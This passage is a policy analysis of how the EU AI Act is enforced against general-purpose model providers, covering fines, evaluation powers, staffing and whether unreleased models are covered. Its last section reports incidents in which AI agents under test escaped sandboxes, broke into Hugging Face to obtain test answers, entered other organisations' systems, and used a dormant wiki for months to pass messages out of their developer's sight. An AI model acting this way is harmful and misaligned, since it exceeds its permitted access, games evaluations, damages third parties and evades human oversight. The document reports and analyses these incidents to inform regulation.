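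Meta has since become more cautious about publishing weights. It released its first Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early September Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of its newest version, 1.3. If Muse Spark 1.2 is a covered model, publishing it for download in the EU would require a full assessment. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it would have to convince the Commission that its own method of assessment was adequate.

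### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers

None of the leading Chinese developers of open models has signed the Code, according to the Commission's list of September 2026. They could still have notified models to the Commission or appointed representatives in the EU without the public knowing, because the Act does not require a provider to announce either step. Under Article 54, a representative has to give the AI Office a copy of its mandate only on request.

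Chinese developers may not have to notify the Commission or appoint a representative for some models, partly because of the open-source exemption. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek has used the similarly permissive MIT licence for its main models since January 2025. Neither duty applies to these models if they are below the compute threshold and the Commission has not designated them.

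Whether Kimi K2 qualifies as open-source is less clear. Moonshot's licence, a modified MIT licence, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently in their products. The model may still qualify because the guidelines allow a licence to require credit for the developer, but the Commission could object that this condition applies only to very large users.

The Act can apply to a Chinese developer even if it has no office in Europe. Tencent has tried to exclude the EU by stating in the licence for its Hunyuan-Large model that the terms do not apply there. But it also put the weights on Hugging Face, so the exclusion may not be clear enough to avoid the Act.

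An earlier dispute under EU data protection law shows how hard enforcement could be. In January 2025 the companies behind DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. Such an order can affect the company's own app, but not a copy of the model on somebody's computer. DeepSeek may respond differently to the AI Office under the AI Act.

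### Which open-weight developers the rules reach

The compute threshold excludes more open-weight models than any developer's decision not to sign does. The table applies the Commission's methods to figures the developers published.

| Open-weight model | Released | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
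| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 17 billion active parameters, 22 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
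| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2.1 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Most of these estimates cover only the main training run, so counting later reinforcement learning and synthetic data would raise them. But Qwen3-235B would need more than twice its estimated compute to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and Kimi K2 more than three times. Only Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above it. Meta, its developer, has not signed the Code and does not have to comply with the Act for that model until August 2027.

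Newer models may well be closer to the threshold or above it. Among the signatories' open models, Mistral's Large 4 is the most likely to be. Mistral is also the easiest of these developers to supervise, because it is based in Paris, has signed the Code, and gets no extra time to bring Large 4 into compliance. Before Large 4, many considered Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model in the world, as Nolan reports, but Z.ai is not on the list of signatories.

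European companies could therefore face the strictest supervision while their customers download equally capable models from developers that have told the AI Office nothing. The Commission can reduce this imbalance by asking Chinese developers for their compute figures and designating their strongest models, without waiting for them to sign the Code. Designation would have more effect on a company with business in the EU, such as Alibaba, which runs cloud data centres in Frankfurt, than on one that only uploads its weights.

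## What can the Commission check, order and fine?

Article 88 of the Act leaves enforcement to the Commission and its AI Office, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes, take the model off the EU market and fine its provider. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* contain the current text of these powers.

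The AI Office normally starts with its technical compliance dialogues, which involve no formal demand. Articles 91, 92 and 93 also let it open a "structured dialogue" before each formal step. The Office can skip this dialogue, so a provider can't delay a request for documents by insisting on talks.

### What can start a case

The AI Office can act on what it finds in its own monitoring, which includes checking whether providers follow a code of practice (*Article 89*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Outsiders can also bring a problem to the Office.

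The scientific panel has the strongest formal role. The European Commission appointed its 60 experts for two years, and they include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a covered model. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members to support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the board of member-state representatives, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on its behalf.

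Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model have a right to complain if they think the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and give reasons, and accepts complaints in any official EU language. The Commission promises confidentiality but does not say when it will reply. A small firm may well hesitate to complain about the supplier its product depends on.

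People who work with a provider can report breaches anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. A hospital that suffers an attack but builds no AI system can't use the channel for downstream providers, and the general complaint tool covers AI systems, not models. The hospital can still write to the AI Office, but it has no formal right to complain about the model.

### Requests for information

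Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. This could include a signatory's records of key decisions. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

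Mätzler reports that the first formal requests, sent in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and it risks a fine for not answering only after a formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider that declines to answer a "simple" request still risks a fine.

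### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the board. It can do this to assess compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a covered model, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. For a systemic risk investigation, it does not have to request documents first, which could save weeks in an urgent case.

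The article mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives its date of entry into force as 10 August 2026, which is eight days after the Commission's powers began.

Under this regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, as long as the access suits the purpose of the evaluation. It sets the deadline and can specify a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

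The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the tests where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The Code similarly restricts what a provider may store from external evaluators' tests.

In the hospital example, the invented company's model broke into 14 of 40 simulated networks. If the AI Office doubted that result and had the model's weights, its testers could train a copy on similar tasks and rerun the test. If the copy broke into 22 networks, or 55%, it would be in the tier that the company reserves for vetted security teams. The company would have to explain why it had not tried this itself.

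Holding the weights of a frontier model would make the Commission or its experts a target for thieves. The regulation requires experts to maintain "appropriate" security protocols but sets no specific standard. Testing on the provider's own servers would usually be safer, but the Commission would then have to trust that the provider had turned logging off.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can recruit experts through an open call and keep a standing list of them, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire a testing firm under the EU's procurement rules.

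Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with others, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule the expert out. This is probably wise, because few people have tested frontier models, and many of those who have did so for the companies that build the models. But the Commission must then decide how much past work for a provider should disqualify an expert.

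A provider can object to an expert, but the objection can lead to the expert's removal only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. This makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

### Orders and binding commitments

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a provider do the following:

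- Take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the general duties on documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU.
- Mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it.
- Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that does not comply with these requests can be fined, so they are orders in practice. Before most such orders, Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, which normally include at least 10 working days to comment.

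The provision that lets the Commission order compliance omits the four duties in Article 55. If a provider skipped its adversarial tests, the Commission could demand the missing records and fine the provider, but apparently could not use this power to order the tests. It would have to evaluate the model before it could impose safeguards. Lawmakers may have wanted evidence of danger before officials could dictate how a company protects its model, but this requirement slows correction when a provider has simply not done the work.

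The Commission can have a model removed from the market without first evaluating it, as long as removal is "necessary and appropriate". In practice, it would need good evidence, because a court would ask whether a milder measure could have worked.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, withdrawal most naturally means stopping new sales, and recall means also ending access for existing customers. Neither measure can recover weights that have already been published.

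A provider of a covered model can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In the hospital example, the company might promise to give hacking tools only to customers whose identity it has checked. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition law, where companies can end an investigation by changing their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

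Commitments can put safeguards in place within weeks, which is a major advantage when a model is already in use. It is less clear what happens if the provider breaks one. The Commission can reopen a closed case, but Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure the Commission requested. A provider could argue that a commitment it volunteered is not such a measure. The Commission would then have to prove that the provider had breached some other duty.

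### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can use all of these powers before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. Once it has opened proceedings, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission limits the reply to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

Three weeks, or about 15 business days, is short for a dispute about test results, because the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. A provider that wanted to answer with new experiments would need an extension, which the Commission can grant if the provider gives good reasons.

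The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, except for internal documents and certain confidential material, but may not share it with the provider. They can therefore check evidence such as a competitor's test results.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision. If a downstream company's complaint started the case, the Commission must hear that company first. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures turn out not to work, the decision relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

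#### Interim measures

The final text keeps the Commission's power to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use this power before opening proceedings if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

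Interim measures are the fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but they may not survive a court challenge. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention them. Those articles let the Commission adopt detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that such rules cannot create a new power to block a model. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so its rules only speed this up. The rules also set no maximum duration for interim measures.

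#### Time limits

The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct ends if it is ongoing. Each formal request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider releases a model in March 2027 with a false test result in its report, the Commission could normally fine it until March 2032. A request for information in March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further requests could extend it to the ten-year limit in March 2037. Time spent on a case before the EU's Court of Justice does not count. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

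The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. Neither the regulation nor Article 101 requires the Commission to announce a case or publish its decision, although other providers would learn from both.

### How large a fine can be

Article 101 allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it wrongly, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is the higher of two amounts:

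maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
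| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

Article 101 sets no lower cap for small companies. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the *lower* of the fixed amount and the percentage. A start-up with €20 million in turnover that provides a general-purpose model can therefore be fined up to €15 million, while the Article 99 rule would cap the fine at €600,000. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a fine of 75% of turnover is unlikely. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

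Article 101(1) sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for all four grounds, including withholding information and refusing access to a model. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum for those two, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, shows that the lower figures come from Article 99(5), which concerns false information given to notified bodies and national authorities. A company with €20 billion in turnover that refused to hand over its test results could be fined up to €600 million, not €200 million.

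Providers and the Commission may disagree about whose turnover determines the cap on fines. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows that Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole corporate group. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as its provider in the EU, so it could argue for a cap based on that company's sales alone. The Commission could reply that the parent company is also a provider because it developed the model.

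Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which regulators use to charge a company for each day it fails to comply. But the article doesn't expressly empower the Commission to impose them, and it sets no rate. A provider that refuses access to its model therefore seems to risk a fine rather than daily penalties.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In July 2026, a Commission official said that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Those two teams do most of the work on general-purpose models, but the compliance team also handles the AI systems the Office now supervises.

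The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. McNeil's Associated Press report, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), says the Office was already adding these people, but Soares reports that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, Politis similarly expects about 40 positions to become available during 2027.

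If all 38 posts went to the two teams, they would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with, although the UK institute does not have to enforce a law.

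The Commission answers that it has built the structures and skills it needs. It can call on the scientific panel and gets support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe reports. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, now advises the Office on testing models.

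Outside experts can help with a few evaluations a year, but they can't replace permanent staff who read every Model Report and notice what is missing. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for early use of the powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right given the Office's current staffing. The Office could also start with breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing report or a refusal to give access, which carry the same maximum fine as a dangerous release.

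### Would a fine outweigh an early release?

Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. Christoph notes that the maximum fine is higher under the EU's data protection law (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%).

Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover expects a new model to earn €400 million a month after costs. Skipping two months of safety tests would earn it an extra €800 million. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so the company would gain €200 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum. If it puts the chance of a maximum fine at one in four, the expected fine is €150 million.

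Losing the EU market could cost the company more than the fine. If it earns €2 billion a year there after costs, losing the market for six months would cost it €1 billion. Adding the maximum fine brings the total to €1.6 billion, so the company would still expect to gain by skipping the tests unless it saw at least an even chance of suffering both penalties. Real companies also risk lawsuits, lost customers and damage to their reputation, which may deter them more than the fine does. But the fine alone is too small to deter a company in a close race with its competitors.

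The Commission would also find it hard to use its strongest power, which is to remove a model from the market. Removing a popular model would cut off every European business that had built a product on it. A narrower restriction, such as disabling a model's hacking tools for unverified customers, would be easier to defend and therefore a more believable threat.

Enforcement may also be slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the platform X, in December 2023, and fined the company €120 million two years later. AI developers often replace their best model within a year, so a fine that took two years would come too late to affect the release it concerned. Christoph argues that the early cases still made platforms take their duties more seriously, well before any fine. The AI Office could have a similar effect if it opens cases promptly and makes them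 public.

Pressure from the United States also makes enforcement politically riskier. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a high price. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company despite such threats, though it had been enforcing that law for longer than the AI Act.

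The Commission has since taken a firmer public position. On 11 September 2026, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

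## Do the rules reach models that are still being tested?

The first serious test of the Commission's new powers concerns models that were still being evaluated. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' explanations. It also faces the legal question of whether the Act covers unreleased models, because the Act's duties mainly concern models on the market and OpenAI had not released one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

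### The incidents, and how the AI Office heard of them

OpenAI tested how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

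Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure had led it to search its records, according to the essay *The Courtesy Regime*. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic counted four such incidents and explained that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although it had told the models they were in a simulation.

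On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both providers had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). In the Hugging Face case, this probably means before OpenAI's role became public, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in itself.

Two older OpenAI incidents emerged later. In the spring, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In May, OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The security researchers who revealed this say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless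 tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

| Incident | Who found it | When the company's role became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI reported it |
| Three organisations entered by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in a search of its own records | 30 July | Anthropic told the Commission before publishing |
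| German wiki | Outside researchers | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident at all. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. They could both be right if OpenAI sent a document that the Commission did not treat as a formal serious-incident report, but neither outlet reports this.

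### What a provider has to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a covered model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
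- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not specify how much harm is "serious", and companies have criticised the definition as too vague to build a reporting procedure on.

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The table compares the Code's categories with the Act's definition.

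| Type of harm | First report due | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's parameters | 5 days | No |
| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Yes |

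Providers have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because it takes longer to establish whether a model contributed to a death, and because an intruder may still be in the system when the provider discovers a breach. For covered models, the Act itself requires only reporting without undue delay, although the law firm BCLP attributes the two-day and five-day limits to it. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, therefore has no fixed deadline.

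The later reports must describe the chain of events, the model's role in it, the harm and the people affected, the corrective measures and the root cause, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to wait.

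### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's case was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Applying the rules step by step supports both conclusions.

The agents were AI systems, since each combined a model with tools and instructions. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, an attack that compromised part of another company's servers is most naturally classed as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Whether OpenAI met that deadline depends on when it first connected its agents with the intrusion. If it made the connection on Monday 13 July, just after the weekend of the attack, the report was due by 18 July. If it learned of the connection only from Hugging Face's announcement, the report was due by 21 July.

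The Act's own definition fits less well. The attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. Cleaning up compromised servers is expensive, but it is debatable whether that amounts to serious harm to property. If the agents reached personal data, the breach might have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. OpenAI had good reason to report the incident, but a company that had not signed the Code could have argued that it had no duty to do so.

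The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, so OpenAI has the duties of Article 55 for that model. This makes the Hugging Face case much easier than one that involved only unreleased models. OpenAI could respond that its unreleased model played the main part in the breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives the unreleased model the "broadest confirmed role". But the definition includes incidents that a system leads to indirectly, so it would be enough if agents running on Sol had contributed significantly to the breach.

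### Incidents without measurable damage

The wiki and RubyGems cases show another limit of the reporting duty. Nobody has shown that the agents on the wiki stole anything or caused measurable harm. At RubyGems, an attempted attack would meet the Act's definition only if it led to one of the listed harms. The Code's five-day deadline applies to a serious breach, and a failed attempt is not obviously a breach.

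Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That interpretation has some support in the text. But a regulator may learn more about loss of control from the wiki incident than from many incidents that do cause damage, because the agents found a channel their developer was not watching and used it for two months.

Arnold and Llerena make a related argument about American reporting laws, which also require actual harm in most of their categories. They want the duty to report to depend on whether the information would change people's understanding of the risk, for example because it reveals an unexpected capability or a security failure. Otherwise, a company must know how serious an incident was before it is required to produce the information needed to judge its seriousness. The same criticism applies to Article 3(49).

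A wider duty would increase the number of trivial reports, and the AI Office has few people to read them. The Office could limit the extra work by asking for near misses in a short quarterly list and reserving the full template for incidents that caused damage. The Code already calls for data on near misses, but only where they seem connected to an incident the provider is reporting anyway.

The Code has one other reporting duty, updating the Model Report, which does not depend on harm. If the agents on the wiki ran on a released model, OpenAI may have had to send the AI Office an update even if it did not have to file an incident report.

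### What the Act excludes

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on AI systems and models before companies place them on the market or put them into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

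cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from a European think tank, points to Article 2(8) and to the facts that the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. On this view the cybersecurity and reporting duties probably did not apply. Lawyers have raised the same objection to the Commission's inquiries, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

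This is the most natural reading of the text for a new model that the developer has never released in any form, but it is much less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion covers only activities before a model is placed on the market, and Sol was already on the market. Switching off its filters for a test did not make it a different model, since the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model.

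Under those guidelines, the rules could also cover the unreleased model. If OpenAI made it by further training a model it had already released, the two would count as one model, which is on the market. If it came from a separate pre-training run, it would be a new model and the exclusion would apply. The Commission therefore needs to know how OpenAI built the model before it can decide which rules apply.

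Suppose the invented company in the hospital example tests a new agent, which escapes and permanently disables a hospital's emergency systems. If the company had built the agent's model by training its current product further, it would have two days to report the incident to the AI Office, but if it had trained the model from scratch, it might not have to report the incident at all. The damage would be the same in both cases, and a new model may well be more dangerous, because the company knows less about it.

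The exclusion can also be too narrow to cover people who pose little risk. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post the models or code from their papers on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, despite its commitment not to interfere with research. A university team may therefore lose the exclusion by uploading a small model, even though the exclusion still covers a company that keeps the world's most capable model on its own servers.

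### Does an escape end the test?

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that a risk materialises when the technology is available, not when a company releases it to the public. Their argument would most naturally start from the Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions.

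The purpose of that exception supports them, because people outside the company are exposed to the model either way. Its wording supports them less. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in the sandbox, and Anthropic had told its models that the targets were simulated, so these accidents are hard to describe as tests of this kind.

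EU courts tend to interpret exceptions narrowly, so a court could still find that an attack on a real company is not a testing "activity". That would remove the obstacle in Article 2(8), but not the one in Article 3(63), which makes no exception for real-world testing. An unreleased research model would still fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 applies only to providers of such models. This argument is therefore a reason to find the result unsatisfactory, but it does not by itself create a duty to report.

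### Can internal use count as release?

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, such as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, "might" count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš also argues that the Act may cover models a company uses only in-house.

Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This can include a system that only the provider uses, because the Act covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use. The definitions alone seem to exclude such a model, because placing a model on the market involves supplying it, and a company does not ordinarily supply a product to itself.

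The recital then makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that covered models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. According to its last two sentences, the definition should not cover models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, although the developer must comply once it places such a model on the market.

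Suppose a developer's staff in Dublin use an unreleased agent every day to write the software behind its public chatbot. There is a reasonable case that the rules cover the model, because the company has put a system into service in the EU for its own use, and the work is arguably essential to a product it sells. The case is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the agent, because the company's own use has to take place in the EU. It is weaker still for a single evaluation in a sandbox, which is done to learn about the model and so falls most naturally under the recital's words on research and development.

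Recitals help interpret the articles but cannot override them, so it would be risky for the Commission to rely on this argument alone. The argument will matter more as developers use their best models to build the next ones. Andrš notes that such work often happens entirely inside the company. A developer could use a model for months in its most sensitive research without ever selling access to it.

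Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible and considers case-by-case assessment too uncertain. He says Parliament and the Council would need to update the Act if the exclusion does cover escaped models. The Commission may have good reasons to wait, since it does not yet know all the facts and a general statement could bind it in a case it has not foreseen. But companies are now deciding whether to report incidents with unreleased models, each applying its own interpretation.

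### Duties that cover development

Some of the Act's other provisions also make little sense if its duties begin only at release. The risk assessment under Article 55(1)(b) must include risks from a covered model's *development*. Under Recital 115, providers should report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". Article 52 can require notification while a model is still in training.

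These provisions can be reconciled with the exclusion. Once a provider places a model on the market, it has to account for the risks that arose during development, including escapes from the test environment. If it never releases the model, the model isn't covered and the duty doesn't apply. On this reading, the exclusion postpones some duties and removes others. If OpenAI later releases the model that played the largest part in the attack, the Model Report should explain the attack and why the company now considers the risk acceptable.

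Waiting until a model is released is too late for incident reporting. A report is useful while other companies can still close the same security gap, but the model might be released six months later or never.

The newest theory is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this theory from people familiar with the matter, whom Bloomberg quoted on 4 December. The Commission would then not have to prove that the break-in met the definition of a serious incident. It could ask whether OpenAI had considered, when it assessed Sol, that agents without filters might leave a sandbox, and what it did to prevent this. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory has to analyse, and the Code's security rules require sandboxes.

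This approach seems the most promising for a model already on the market. It does not avoid the research exclusion for a wholly new model, because the duty to assess risks also comes from Article 55. Anthropic's cases, too, will depend largely on whether the Claude models involved were on the EU market during the tests.

An amended law could sensibly keep some protection for research. Testers have to switch off filters to find out what a model can do, and a company that expected a fine for every surprising result might run fewer such tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered only by risk assessments would encourage companies to skip the assessments, unless the law also set minimum requirements for them. A narrow amendment could exempt tests inside the laboratory but require a report whenever a model, released or not, gains unauthorised access to someone else's system.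 A company can establish whether such access occurred without first settling what "placing on the market" means.

### From questions to possible investigations

The Commission's first requests, dated 24 August, went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later said they concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin reports that one question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Nearly all of these companies had no known incident, so the AI Office could use their answers to learn what precautions are normal in the industry and compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's with them.

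On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models' reasoning, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission has not announced a qualified alert from the panel.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk wrote on 24 November that the Commission had asked for additional information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is not clear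 whether these questions were part of the October requests or a further round.

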